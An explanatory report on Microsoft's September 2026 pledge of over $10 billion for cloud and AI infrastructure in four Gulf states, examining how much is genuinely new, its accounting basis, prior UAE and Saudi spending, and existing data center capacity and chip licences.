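# Microsoft's September 2026 Gulf pledge and its existing footprint in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait

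## What Microsoft pledged in September 2026

On 23 September 2026, Microsoft announced that it would spend more than $10 billion by 2030 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait. It did not break the sum down by country or project.

Microsoft already had data centers in the region, and in November 2025 it had put its spending in the UAE alone at $15.2 billion for 2023 to 2029 (the UAE programme). Some of the September pledge may therefore be money that Microsoft had already promised or would have spent anyway. It is hard to tell how much, partly because the company has disclosed so little and partly because "new" spending can mean several things.

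### What a cloud company spends money on

A data center is a building full of servers, with their power supply and cooling. A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area from which a provider sells computing services. A bank that rents Azure from a region in its own country can keep its records under that country's law, and its systems respond quickly because the data travels a short distance. The legal benefit matters a lot to many customers. IDC (2026), a market research firm, listed the use of local "sovereign" data centers, which keep data under a state's own law, as a top-tier spending priority for enterprises, at 31 percent.

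A region may contain several availability zones. Each zone consists of one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and networking, so if one zone fails, the others can keep running. If the bank runs its payment system in two zones at once, a fire or power cut in one will not stop payments. Zones offer less protection against an event that affects the whole area, such as a war.

IDC put the cost of a cloud region for Amazon Web Services, Microsoft's largest competitor in cloud computing, at $5.3 billion in Saudi Arabia and $5 billion in the UAE. Microsoft's pledge for four countries is about as large as those two figures combined, although the two companies may not count the same things.

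Accountants sort a cloud company's spending into several classes, so it matters which ones the pledge includes. Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets such as buildings, servers and chips. Operating expenditure is the running cost of the business, such as salaries and offices. Cost of goods sold is the direct cost of delivering what the company sells, which for a cloud service includes electricity and the day-to-day operation of the data centers. An equity investment is money paid for a share in another company, which may or may not use it to build a data center.

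Audited accounts list these classes separately, but companies are free to combine them in press announcements and often do, calling the total an investment. Microsoft did so in its November 2025 post on the UAE, which gave a total of just over $7.3 billion for 2023 to 2025: a $1.5 billion stake in the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, more than $4.6 billion of capital spending on data centers, and more than $1.2 billion of local operating costs. Over a third of the total went on something other than data centers.

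Operating costs deserve particular suspicion in a multiyear plan. A data center that opened in 2022 will still need electricity in 2028, and the company will still have to pay its sales staff. If a pledge includes these costs, part of it is money the company would spend even if it built nothing new.

### Three senses of "new"

Suppose a company promises $7 million for a site and later announces $10 million, a total that includes the original $7 million. Only $3 million of the announcement is new, and the company has not yet spent any of the $10 million.

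If "new" means not previously announced, the new amount is $3 million. An outsider can work this figure out from old press releases, provided that the old and new announcements cover the same things.

If "new" means newly decided, it covers only money that was not already in the company's plans, public or not, so only an insider can measure it. For example, if the board had approved $9 million of a $10 million pledge a year earlier but disclosed only $7 million, then $3 million would be newly announced but only $1 million newly decided. The other $2 million would have been approved earlier without being disclosed. The newly decided amount normally cannot exceed the newly announced amount, since companies seldom announce spending they have not yet decided on.

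If "new" means above the earlier yearly rate, the amount of new spending depends on how many years the pledge covers. For example, if the company had been spending $2 million a year on the site, a $10 million pledge over four years would raise spending to $2.5 million a year, adding $2 million over the period. If the same $10 million covered five years, spending would stay at $2 million a year, and none of it would be new in this sense.

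So the same announcement contains $3 million, $1 million, $2 million or nothing new, depending on which question is asked. The newly announced amount also depends on how much of the old pledge is left and whether the new one includes it, which matters a good deal in the Gulf. If the company had already spent $4 million of the promised $7 million, and the $10 million counts only future spending, the overlap shrinks to $3 million and the newly announced part grows to $7 million. If the company meant the $10 million to come on top of the old pledge, all of it is newly announced.

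### The announcement

Microsoft announced the plan during the week of the United Nations General Assembly, when heads of state and ministers gather in New York. *Microsoft announces technology framework with UAE, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia* (Combs, 2026), published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, used the company's term, a "new framework". Other coverage presents the plan as Microsoft's own. The article's photo caption, which describes the framework as "focusing on" the four countries, fits that account better than the headline, where "with" could suggest an agreement that their governments had joined.

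Microsoft set out the plan in a post on its policy blog, On the Issues. *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* (Warner, 2026), published by the news site Semafor, links to the post. The post's title begins *Microsoft strengthens its commitment to the Middle East* and names technology, digital resilience and people as the areas of investment. Digital resilience is Microsoft's term for keeping data and services available and protected through attack, war or cable cuts. By using the word "strengthens", Microsoft presents the pledge as an addition to an existing commitment.

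Microsoft said it plans more than $10 billion of capital and operating expenditure by 2030 to expand its cloud and AI infrastructure in Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to Eastmoney's *微软重金押注中东* (2026), a Chinese financial newsflash. TradeArabia's *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026) and Sina's *微软计划2030年前向中东投资超100亿美元，加强AI基础设施建设* (2026), which credits the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, also describe the sum as capital and operating expenditure. All three reports also list the four states in the same alphabetical order, so they probably drew on one text from Microsoft, and the phrase about capital and operating spending is probably the company's own.

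That phrase means that some unknown share of the $10 billion will pay for salaries, offices and services, in old facilities as well as new ones, rather than for construction. It is unclear whether Microsoft used "operating expenditure" in the accounting sense or in the looser sense common in announcements. The accounting sense would exclude electricity for data centers, which belongs to the cost of goods sold. The looser sense covers every running cost, so Microsoft's data center power bills in all four countries would count toward the total. The phrase does not mention equity, and Microsoft does not plan to put capital into two of its partners in the region, Saudi Arabia's Humain and Qatar's Qai.

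The announcement covered more than infrastructure. Sina categorized it under cybersecurity and skills as well as cloud and AI, and the word "people" in Microsoft's title also suggests a broader scope. Training courses and security staff are running costs, so if the $10 billion pays for them, they belong to its operating share. Microsoft also plans to spend more than $400 million on subsea and land cables across the Middle East by 2030. ServerNews' *К 2030 году Microsoft инвестирует в страны Персидского залива $10 млрд* (2026), a Russian trade report, presented the cables as additional to the $10 billion, but other accounts don't make clear whether the $10 billion includes them. The cables equal only about 4 percent of that sum, so counting them separately would change the total little.

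Microsoft pledged "more than" $10 billion with no upper limit, so spending either $10.1 billion or $14 billion would meet the pledge. Any calculation based on $10 billion, including those below, therefore gives a minimum.

### Brad Smith's account

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, gave the fullest explanation of the pledge in an interview with Reuters on the day of the announcement. Geo News carried the Reuters story as *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026). Several of Smith's remarks bear on how much of the money is new.

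Smith told Reuters that the sum reflects the "ongoing build-out of infrastructure and also the expansion of operations in the region". "Ongoing" indicates that at least part of the money continues construction already under way. "Expansion of operations" implies growth, though it could mean more data centers in service, more employees, or both, and it is consistent with the operating expenditure in the company's formula. Any single word is weak evidence, because Arab News' *Microsoft plans to invest over $10bn in the Gulf* (2026) carries the same Reuters story with slightly different wording in this quotation. Both versions, however, describe continued building and growing operations.

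The second remark concerned the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. "We're sustaining all the investments we planned to make before this conflict started," Smith said, "and we're in fact adding to them." By this account, Microsoft's Gulf spending consists of investments decided before the war and additions to them. Only the additions are newly decided, in the sense introduced above. If the September pledge includes both, as the setting of the interview suggests, then only part of it is new.

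Smith did not say how large the addition is. An extra $200 million on top of $9.8 billion would fit his statement, and so would an extra $6 billion on top of $4 billion. He also did not say that the prewar plans had been public. Microsoft might have decided in 2025 on a project in Kuwait or Saudi Arabia and never announced a figure for it. That money would be newly announced in September 2026 even though Microsoft had already decided to spend it, so the newly announced part of the pledge could be much larger than whatever Microsoft added after February.

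Smith also spoke of "an aggressive spending schedule". This is weak support for an increase, because a company can spend the same total faster, and the interview includes no earlier rate for comparison.

Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could not break down the planned investment by country or specific project, citing factors including security. Security is a credible reason to withhold project figures, because attackers had struck Amazon Web Services data centers in Bahrain and the UAE during the war, and a list of projects with their prices would show an enemy where the most valuable buildings are. It is a less obvious reason to withhold the four national totals. Smith's wording allows for other reasons, some of which could be commercial. For example, a government that learned it had the smallest share might ask Microsoft to explain the difference.

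Microsoft has been less open about this pledge than it was about its UAE investment ten months earlier. In its November 2025 post on the UAE, Microsoft complained of a "rhetorical race to announce ever larger, sky-high numbers" in the technology industry, promised to be "transparent about our investment details", and gave separate amounts for equity, capital spending and local operating costs. Reuters reported no such breakdown of the September 2026 pledge. Without one, readers can't compare the capital spending in the pledge with that of 2023 to 2025.

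Only Microsoft knows what it had decided by February 2026, so Smith's statement is the best evidence available, though outsiders cannot check it. Companies usually want large sums to look new, so his admission that much of this one continues older plans seems to run against Microsoft's interest, which makes it more believable. But Smith had a motive to stress continuity as well as growth, and his statement does both. Gulf governments and customers wanted to hear during the war that Microsoft was staying, and "sustaining all the investments" was a message likely to reassure them. Warner called the move a vote of confidence in a region whose technology ambitions the war had thrown into doubt.

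Microsoft's leaders have publicly tied themselves to a figure, and they are senior enough that a quiet retreat would be embarrassing. The plan is not a contract, though, and does not guarantee that the money will be spent. Microsoft could slow down if demand fell, chips did not arrive or the war spread. The $7.3 billion in the UAE post is a firmer figure, because nearly all of the period it covers had passed when Microsoft published it.

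### Which years count

Reuters reported that Microsoft would invest the money "between now and 2030", which leaves the start date unclear. Taken literally, the period begins on 23 September 2026. But companies budget by the year, so the total may well include spending from earlier in 2026. The period could also start on 1 July, the first day of Microsoft's financial year. January 2026 is the more natural alternative to September, because Microsoft counted by calendar year in its UAE post.

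The end date is no clearer. "By 2030" strictly means before 2030 begins, but many companies use it for a target they mean to reach during that year. TradeArabia wrote "through 2030", which includes the whole year. Eastmoney used both readings in one item. Its headline has a phrase that literally means "before 2030", and its text has one closer to "up to 2030". Translators and editors probably chose these phrases without much thought about accounting. TradeArabia wrote in English and seems to have followed Microsoft's text closely, so its version is perhaps slightly more reliable. That favors the end of 2030, but not by enough to rule out the end of 2029.

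Dividing $10 billion by the length of each possible period shows how much depends on this.

| Counting starts | Counting ends | Length in years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | End of 2029 | 4.0 | $2.5 billion |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 5.0 | $2.0 billion |
| 23 September 2026 | End of 2029 | 3.3 | $3.1 billion |
| 23 September 2026 | End of 2030 | 4.3 | $2.3 billion |

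The highest average is 50% higher than the lowest, though both come from the same announcement. Someone could use the third row to argue that Microsoft has sharply raised its spending in the Gulf, or the second to argue that it is only keeping up its earlier pace. The fourth row combines a literal reading of Reuters' "now" with TradeArabia's "through 2030". It is the most reasonable starting point, but it depends on the exact wording of those two reports.

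### How the press described the sum

Several headlines presented the whole pledge as new money, and many readers will have seen only a headline. *Microsoft unveils huge spending expansion in Middle East* (Hale, 2026), a TechRadar report, had a headline that continued with "new multi-billion dollar sums going to Gulf States". The summary line under it was more cautious, saying that Microsoft "continues to invest heavily" in the region. In Turkey, *Microsoft Körfez'e 10 milyar dolar yatırıyor* (Oral, 2026), in the business daily Dünya, had a headline about AI money flowing to the Middle East. The article's summary assigns the full $10 billion to cloud and AI infrastructure and does not mention operating costs.

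Warner's "doubles down" and "accelerating investment" fall somewhere in between. "Doubles down" means increasing an existing commitment, which is close to what Smith described, but "accelerating" means the yearly rate is rising, which can't be confirmed without knowing the earlier rate. Warner also called the pledge a drop in the bucket compared with global spending on AI.

Reuters gave the most restrained account. Its story, as carried by Geo News, says Microsoft "is planning to invest" the money, without describing the sum as new or comparing it with earlier pledges. Reuters had the interview and the other outlets mostly had the announcement, so its account should prevail where they conflict. None of the outlets with stronger headlines gave evidence that would overturn it. Those headlines are better explained by headline writers' habit of assuming that any large sum a company announces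 is new.

Unlike other reports, a newsflash from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost on 24 September 2026, *微软计划2030年前向中东投资超100亿美元，加强AI基础设施建设*, stated that the $10 billion includes the $7.9 billion UAE investment plan that Microsoft announced in 2025. If that is true, only a little over $2.1 billion of the pledge was new, and Microsoft had already announced most of the "new sums" in the headlines ten months earlier.

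TMTPost stated that the new total includes the remainder of the earlier UAE programme. Its figure for that remainder is correct, since subtracting the $7.3 billion that Microsoft reported for 2023 to 2025 from the programme's $15.2 billion leaves $7.9 billion for 2026 to 2029. But TMTPost gave no source for the overlap, and Reuters, which had asked about the breakdown, did not report it. By confirming the overlap, Microsoft would have disclosed how most of the money divides between the UAE and the other three states, which Smith declined to do. However, the UAE figure was already public, so repeating it would not have revealed a secret. The writer may have learned of the overlap from Microsoft, or may have seen the two figures and assumed that one included the other.

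The $7.9 billion covers spending from January 2026, whereas Reuters describes the pledge as running "between now and 2030", which starts it in September. Microsoft had presumably spent some of the $7.9 billion by 23 September, so on Reuters' dates the pledge can include at most the part not yet spent. It could include the full amount only if it counted spending from January.

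## Spending figures published before the pledge

The $7.9 billion that TMTPost counted within the September pledge comes from Microsoft's November 2025 post on the UAE, which broke down the company's spending there by period and type. Far fewer figures are public for the other three states. A Saudi minister gave one in 2023, and the headlines of Microsoft's project announcements for Qatar and Kuwait included none.

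### The UAE programme line by line

Microsoft split the $15.2 billion at the end of 2025. The right-hand column below adds the two periods together.

| | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 to 2029 | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity investment in G42 | $1.5 billion | None listed | $1.5 billion |
| Capital expenditure | More than $4.6 billion | More than $5.5 billion | About $10.1 billion |
| Operating expenditure and cost of goods sold | More than $1.2 billion | Almost $2.4 billion | About $3.6 billion |
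| Total | Just over $7.3 billion | More than $7.9 billion | $15.2 billion |

Microsoft had already spent nearly half of the $15.2 billion when it published these figures, although many readers probably took the whole sum as a promise. Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025) compared the full sum with Microsoft's pledges in Indonesia, France and the UK, which were usually around $2 billion to $3 billion. The full sum is about six times the size of those pledges, and the part not yet spent is about three times their size.

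The second period also includes projects that Microsoft was already building. Microsoft said its $5.5 billion of capital expenditure covered "ongoing and planned expansion", including steps it would announce in Abu Dhabi that week. Two days later, Microsoft and G42 announced 200 megawatts of additional data center capacity. According to *Microsoft, G42 announce 200 MW data centre capacity expansion in the UAE*, a Reuters story reposted by LexisNexis, the expansion was part of the commitment of more than $15 billion. The announcement involved no new money, so adding the expansion's cost to the $15.2 billion would count it twice.

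MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Deepens UAE AI Push with $15B Investment* reported that none of Microsoft's announced funds would go to Stargate UAE, a separate and very large data center project.

Microsoft is the only source for the spending breakdown. The Abu Dhabi Media Office, which publishes the emirate's official news, gave the same figures, but it evidently copied the company's wording, since its text refers to "our $1.5 billion equity investment in G42".

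Microsoft may have counted some spending twice, because it included the cost of goods sold. In ordinary accounts, this cost includes depreciation, a yearly charge that spreads the price of a server or building over its useful life. If Microsoft counted both the purchase and the depreciation, the same money would appear in two rows of the table.

The $2.4 billion that Microsoft planned for all its UAE running costs from 2026 to 2029 probably didn't include full depreciation. If Microsoft writes off its UAE assets over ten years on average, which is slow for servers, the $4.6 billion of earlier purchases would cause about $1.8 billion of depreciation in that period, and the $5.5 billion of later purchases about $1.1 billion more. The total of $2.9 billion is more than the planned running costs, so the $2.4 billion can't include full depreciation unless the assets last considerably longer than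 ten years.

### Spending per year

The two periods differ in length, so their totals can't be compared directly. The G42 stake also distorts the comparison, because Microsoft bought it in a single transaction in 2024 and listed no equity for later years. Excluding the stake, Microsoft spent about $5.8 billion in the first period and planned to spend $7.9 billion in the second.

The table below gives the yearly averages. The middle column shows what happens if the spending began only in mid-2023.

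| Billions of dollars per year | 2023 to 2025, counted as 3 years | 2023 to 2025, counted as 2.5 years | 2026 to 2029, 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 1.53 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| Running costs | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.93 | 2.32 | 1.98 |

On a three-year count, the yearly total rises by about 2 percent, which is too little to be meaningful because Microsoft rounded its figures and put "more than" before most of them. Yearly capital expenditure falls by about 10 percent. To match its earlier rate, Microsoft would have to spend about $6.1 billion on capital in 2026 to 2029, about $600 million above the figure it gave. "More than $5.5 billion" could in principle include that amount, but a company that expected to spend $6.1 billion would probably have written "more than $6 billion".

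If the programme started in mid-2023, the total falls by about 15 percent instead of staying flat, and capital expenditure falls by a quarter. The evidence for this date is Microsoft's remark that it began its AI initiative in the UAE "roughly two and a half years ago", which points to about May 2023. Microsoft also dated the programme from "the start of this initiative in 2023".

Other wording suggests that the first period began in January 2023. Microsoft ended that period with the calendar year and began the second on the first day of 2026, so it seems to have counted in whole years. Capital Brief, a business news site, reported that Microsoft had invested roughly $5.8 billion in the UAE "since the beginning of 2023". That sum matches the first period without the G42 stake, which suggests that the reporter was working from the same accounts. But Microsoft's own phrase was "beginning in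 2023", which the reporter could easily have reworded without asking about the month. Microsoft also had staff and data centers in the UAE before the initiative, and their costs ran through the whole of 2023. Three years is therefore the better assumption for the length of the first period, but it is not certain.

Neither count shows Microsoft's UAE spending speeding up. In November 2025, the company planned to keep spending at about the same yearly rate but shift some of the money from construction and equipment to running costs. Excluding equity, running costs rise from about 21 percent of the total to about 30 percent.

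However, these averages don't show how spending changed within each period. If Microsoft spent $1 billion in 2023, $1.8 billion in 2024 and $3 billion in 2025, the average would still be $1.93 billion, but spending $1.98 billion a year from 2026 would be a sharp cut from 2025. Spending may well have risen this way, because a company needs land, power and export licenses before it can install chips.

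The timing of chip purchases could also shift a lot of spending from one period to the other. Under licenses from the Biden administration, Microsoft had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip used as a common unit for counting newer ones, in the UAE. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft did not disclose when it would pay for them. If it paid for most of them after the end of 2025, that spending counts toward the $5.5 billion and leaves less of it for buildings.

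It is also unclear what the running costs paid for. Microsoft had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE in November 2025. Running costs of $400 million a year come to about $400,000 per person, which is likely more than the average salary and office space cost, so much of the money probably went to electricity, maintenance and other data center costs.

### How leased data centers enter the figures

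Microsoft doesn't own every data center it uses. Khazna Data Centers, a unit of G42, is to deliver the 200 megawatts announced in November 2025, so Microsoft may be renting that capacity. How Microsoft accounts for a lease determines which row of the table it belongs in and how much it adds.

Microsoft follows United States accounting rules, which divide leases into two kinds. A finance lease resembles a purchase paid in installments. A lease is a finance lease if, for example, ownership passes to the tenant at the end, the lease covers most of the building's useful life, or the payments add up to nearly all of the building's value. An operating lease is closer to ordinary renting, where the owner takes back a building that still has plenty of useful life.

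In its annual reports, Microsoft includes finance leases in property and equipment, alongside the buildings it owns, and records operating leases separately. The headline capital expenditure figure it gives investors each quarter also includes finance leases. Microsoft counts the value of a finance lease when the lease begins, even though it pays the landlord over many years. It records the rent on an operating lease as a running cost each year, generally under cost of goods sold for a data center.

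If Microsoft rented a data center for 15 years from the start of 2027 at $20 million a year, the payments would be worth about $200 million at the outset, at an interest rate between 5 and 6 percent. As a finance lease, the building would add about $200 million to capital expenditure in 2027. As an operating lease, it would add $20 million a year to running costs, or $60 million by the end of 2029. The finance lease would therefore put more than three times as much into the programme for the same building and rent.

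Microsoft did not explain in the UAE post how it treated leases. Companies also publish a narrower measure of capital expenditure that counts the cash paid for property and equipment but excludes finance leases. If the $5.5 billion follows that measure, it could understate the capacity Microsoft is adding, because it would include the cost of servers in a building held under a finance lease but not the cost of the building.

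Planned capital expenditure falls while running costs rise by half, possibly because Microsoft is moving toward renting data centers. A landlord would then pay for the building, and Microsoft would pay for the chips and the rent. Ordinary growth produces much the same pattern, though, since every data center finished in 2025 needs power and maintenance in each of the next four years. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

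The September pledge may also include lease payments, because Microsoft described it as capital and operating expenditure. Rent due in 2028 under a lease signed in 2025, for example, may count toward the $10 billion even though Microsoft committed to it before the pledge.

### Saudi Arabia's $2.1 billion

Microsoft announced a Saudi cloud region on 6 February 2023 at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. The dollar figure that the press gave for the project came from the Saudi government. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology reported in *LEAP 23 Announces Investments worth over $9 Billion to Support Future Technologies* (2023) that its minister, Abdullah Al-Swaha, had listed Microsoft among the investors, "with a $2.1 billion investment in a hyperscale cloud". "Hyperscale" refers to the very large data centers that the biggest cloud companies run.

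Microsoft (2023) did not repeat the minister's number in its own release that day, or give any other spending figure. It "shared its intention to invest" in a new region and quoted the Saudi vice minister on the benefits for startups and small businesses.

Al-Swaha gave no timeframe either, according to *Saudi Arabia says tech giants to invest more than $9 billion*, a Reuters story in Arab News. Oracle, which he also named, told Reuters it would spend its $1.5 billion over several years. Microsoft's $2.1 billion has no start date, end date or breakdown by type of spending. Over four years it would come to $525 million a year, and over ten years to $210 million.

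The minister's figure of $2.1 billion is probably a fair indication of what the two sides had discussed in 2023, but Microsoft did not publicly commit to it. The minister had reason to choose a generous figure because he was opening a conference meant to display foreign investment. The amounts in the ministry's release also fall slightly short of its stated total of "more than $9 billion". Those for Microsoft, Oracle and Huawei, plus $434 million that seems to belong to a Zoom project and $4.5 billion for other investments, add up to about $8.9 billion. But the minister was unlikely to invent a number for a company that was announcing its project at the same event, and $2.1 billion is close to the usual size of the country pledges that Semafor described.

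The $2.1 billion figure may also be out of date. Microsoft planned its Saudi region before the boom in AI chips raised the cost of equipping a data center. Amazon Web Services announced $5.3 billion for its own Saudi region, two and a half times as much, though the two projects may differ in size. When the Microsoft region opened in November 2026, MCIT called it a new phase in the company's "long-term investment in Saudi Arabia". Microsoft had presumably spent much of the $2.1 billion on construction before the September pledge.

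Microsoft's 2023 release gives one large dollar figure, a revenue forecast from an IDC study that Microsoft sponsored. The study projected that Microsoft, its partners and its cloud customers would together generate about $24 billion in new revenues in Saudi Arabia over four years, compared with the 2022 level. Most of these businesses are independent of Microsoft, and the forecast does not show how much Microsoft would spend.

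IDC also expected Microsoft's partners to earn about $8 for every dollar of Microsoft's cloud revenue by 2026. If that ratio had held throughout, Microsoft's own share of the $24 billion would have been at most about $2.7 billion, even if none of the total went to its customers. IDC dated the study June 2022, eight months before Microsoft announced the region, so the forecast covered all of Microsoft's cloud business in the country, not just the new data centers.

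### Qatar and Kuwait

Microsoft lists its data center announcements for the wider region on one page. The headlines about the opening in Qatar, the planned data center region in Kuwait and construction progress in Saudi Arabia give no spending figures, but a headline about India in the same list gives $3 billion over two years.

Two days after the September pledge, ServerNews reviewed Microsoft's earlier spending in the Middle East. It gave a country figure for the UAE but none for Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait. The review left out the Saudi minister's $2.1 billion figure, so the lack of Qatari and Kuwaiti figures in it is only modest evidence that none were ever published. A local speech or government document may have given a sum that the international trade press missed.

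Without earlier figures, nobody outside Microsoft can calculate a yearly rate of spending for Qatar or Kuwait. Microsoft already runs a cloud region in Qatar, so it has spent money there, and some of its spending there by 2030 will go toward keeping that region running. In Kuwait, where the cloud region is still planned, a larger share should go toward construction. The amount each country will receive is unknown.

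### The mistaken claim of a UAE pledge in April 2026

In April 2026, the website AI in Arabia reported in *Microsoft Bets $10 Billion on the UAE* that Brad Smith had announced a $10 billion investment in the UAE for 2026 to 2029 during a visit to Abu Dhabi on 3 April. If that were true, the September pledge could be little more than the same $10 billion with three countries added.

Smith was in Tokyo when Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment in Japan from 2026 through 2029. The investment was organized around "Technology, Trust, and Talent" and included a plan to train more than one million engineers and other workers by 2030. Jiji Press' *Microsoft to Invest Record 10 B. Dlrs in Japan* (2026) reported the same sum and years from Tokyo on 3 April, and named SoftBank and the cloud company Sakura Internet as Microsoft's partners. ServerNews also listed the April commitment as Japan's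 in its article on the Gulf pledge.

The AI in Arabia story has the same three pillars, training target and years, with the names of places and companies changed, apparently by an automatic search and replace that left many errors. The article converts the investment into yen, cites a labor forecast from "the UAE METI" (METI is Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry), and lists Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC as training partners. It refers to "UAEese" workers and to the "Tadawul 225", which combines the name of the Saudi stock exchange with the number in Japan's Nikkei 225 share index. SoftBank has become "PIF Corp.", a telecom giant with the initials of Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

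The article could still mislead someone who checked it quickly against Microsoft's real UAE figures. It describes a second commitment to the UAE in the same week, worth $5.5 billion, and gives a combined total of $15.5 billion for the region. The $5.5 billion equals the capital expenditure Microsoft planned in the UAE for 2026 to 2029, and the $15.5 billion is close to the $15.2 billion programme. Both matches appear to be coincidences. The $5.5 billion was probably for Singapore, since the article also mentions "NTU the UAE", and NTU is the usual abbreviation for Singapore's Nanyang Technological University.

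Microsoft's actual commitment in Japan ends in 2029, as does its UAE programme. In its UAE post, Microsoft called 2029 "the end of this decade". Semafor reported that end date in November 2025 as "by 2030", the phrase reporters later used for the Gulf pledge. Microsoft may therefore have meant the Gulf spending to end in 2029 too. This weakens the case for including 2030, which rests largely on the words "through 2030" in TradeArabia, and makes the two readings about equally likely.

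## Data centers already operating in the UAE and Qatar

The record of Microsoft's buildings and chips in the UAE and Qatar shows which projects went ahead, so it is a partial check on the dollar figures.

### The Dubai and Abu Dhabi regions

Microsoft opened its first two Middle Eastern cloud regions in June 2019, one in Dubai and one in Abu Dhabi. Both offered Azure and Office 365 from the start, and two sets of business applications were due by the end of that year, according to Lorimer's post on the company's Azure blog, *First Microsoft cloud regions in Middle East now available*.

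Microsoft lists three availability zones in Dubai and mentions none in Abu Dhabi. It added the zones after opening the Dubai region. Martechvibe's *Microsoft Launches Azure Availability Zones in UAE*, a trade report published after the Covid pandemic began, named Emirates Group and three large banks among the customers already using them. The Abu Dhabi region is about 131 kilometers from the Dubai one, according to *UAE Central (Abu Dhabi)*, a listing on the cloud price-tracking site CloudPrice. By using both regions, a bank can keep a distant second copy of its records without sending them abroad.

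Some of the first customers of Microsoft's UAE data centers came from other countries. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft opens first Middle Eastern Azure regions* listed Kuwait Finance House and Gulf Air, Bahrain's national airline, alongside Dubai Airports and other Emirati organizations. Spending in the UAE can therefore serve customers elsewhere in the Gulf, so even a country-by-country breakdown of the September pledge would not fully show where those customers are.

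Since 2023, most public information about growth in these regions has been about spending and AI chips. Data center companies usually measure size in megawatts, the amount of electricity a site can supply. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a megawatt figure for its existing UAE data centers, so outsiders can't tell how much capacity its capital spending up to 2025 bought.

### The 200-megawatt expansion

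The largest known addition is the 200-megawatt expansion of November 2025, which G42's subsidiary Khazna is building as part of the UAE programme.

The 200-megawatt expansion is large for the UAE. All the data centers operating in the country in 2026 had a combined capacity of 476 megawatts, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026), a Dubai newspaper report, so the expansion equals about 42 percent of that. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026), a legal guide, cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that UAE data centers used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The expansion would use about 1.75 terawatt-hours a year if it ran constantly at full load.

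Microsoft and G42 said in a joint release, carried by Zawya as *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE's digital future with major data centre expansion*, that the 200 megawatts of new capacity would "start coming online before the end of 2026". A single hall of servers running by then would meet that commitment. In *Microsoft ramps up $15.2b UAE investment to supercharge AI growth*, a Gulf News article, Varghese went further than the release and wrote that the partners were adding the full 200 megawatts by the end of 2026.

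As of 8 December 2026, three weeks before the deadline, neither Microsoft nor Khazna appears to have announced that any of this capacity was running. This means that the expansion was very probably unfinished when Microsoft made the September pledge, and that some of the money spent after September will go toward equipping it.

The companies did not name a site. *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project*, a profile by the market research firm Blackridge Research, lists Microsoft as the main tenant of a 100-megawatt data center that Khazna is building in Ajman, one of the smaller emirates, with partial operation expected by December 2026. The date fits the joint release, but the profile is a weak source, and Ajman could supply only half of the 200 megawatts. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026), an article in The National, described Khazna on 8 December as still "set to deliver" the Ajman site.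 If Microsoft's first capacity is there, it had probably not started operating by then.

Khazna announced the Ajman project in October 2024 and planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, as S&P Global (2025) reported. If Blackridge Research is right about the tenant, half of the expansion that Microsoft and G42 announced in November 2025 had already been public for a year. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM also found the announcement unsurprising, citing an earlier plan by Microsoft and its partners to put $5.1 billion into the UAE's data center regions over four years. That sum includes the partners' money, so it isn't comparable with Microsoft's own figures.

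In December 2026, Khazna finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the UAE–US AI Campus, a planned 5-gigawatt site, and began commissioning them, which means testing power and cooling before normal operation. This capacity is separate from Microsoft's 200-megawatt expansion. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* does not connect the buildings to Microsoft, and Chambers lists the campus and the expansion as separate projects. They share a developer, size and target year, so a reader could confuse them and wrongly conclude that Microsoft's capacity was nearly ready.

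Chambers also lists a $544 million data center by du, an Emirati telecom operator, "with Microsoft". The wording suggests that du is building it, so du may be paying for much of it.

### Counting the chips

For most of this period, Microsoft needed a US export license to bring the most advanced AI chips into the UAE. The Biden administration allowed it to send some to one of Microsoft's own facilities there, reportedly to limit China's influence in the Gulf's technology sector, according to GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE*.

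The licenses Microsoft received in September 2025 cover Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, equivalent to 60,400 A100s. They would raise Microsoft's total from 21,500 to 81,900 A100-equivalents, or 3.8 times the earlier stock. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) described the new licenses as "nearly tripling" Microsoft's computing power in the UAE. That description may compare only the new chips with the earlier stock, since the addition alone is 2.8 times as large.

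The figure of 60,400 A100 equivalents measures computing power, and the number of physical chips is much smaller. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) mistook the equivalents for actual GB300s when it said that Microsoft could ship "more than 60,000 Nvidia chips". Microsoft did not publish its conversion rate, but Nvidia's specifications allow an estimate. In 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI work, a GB300 GPU is about eight times as fast as an A100, so 60,400 equivalents would be about 7,500 GPUs. The performance score in the US export rules also includes the GB300's speed in a 4-bit format, which raises the ratio to about twelve and lowers the estimate to about 5,000 GPUs.

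The earlier stock is harder to convert into a number of chips because it mixes A100s with H100s and H200s, which are each about three times as fast as an A100. It could be 21,500 chips if nearly all were A100s, or about 7,000 if nearly all were H100s and H200s. A count based on speed also gives an H100 and an H200 equal weight, although the H200 has about 75 percent more memory and can handle larger models.

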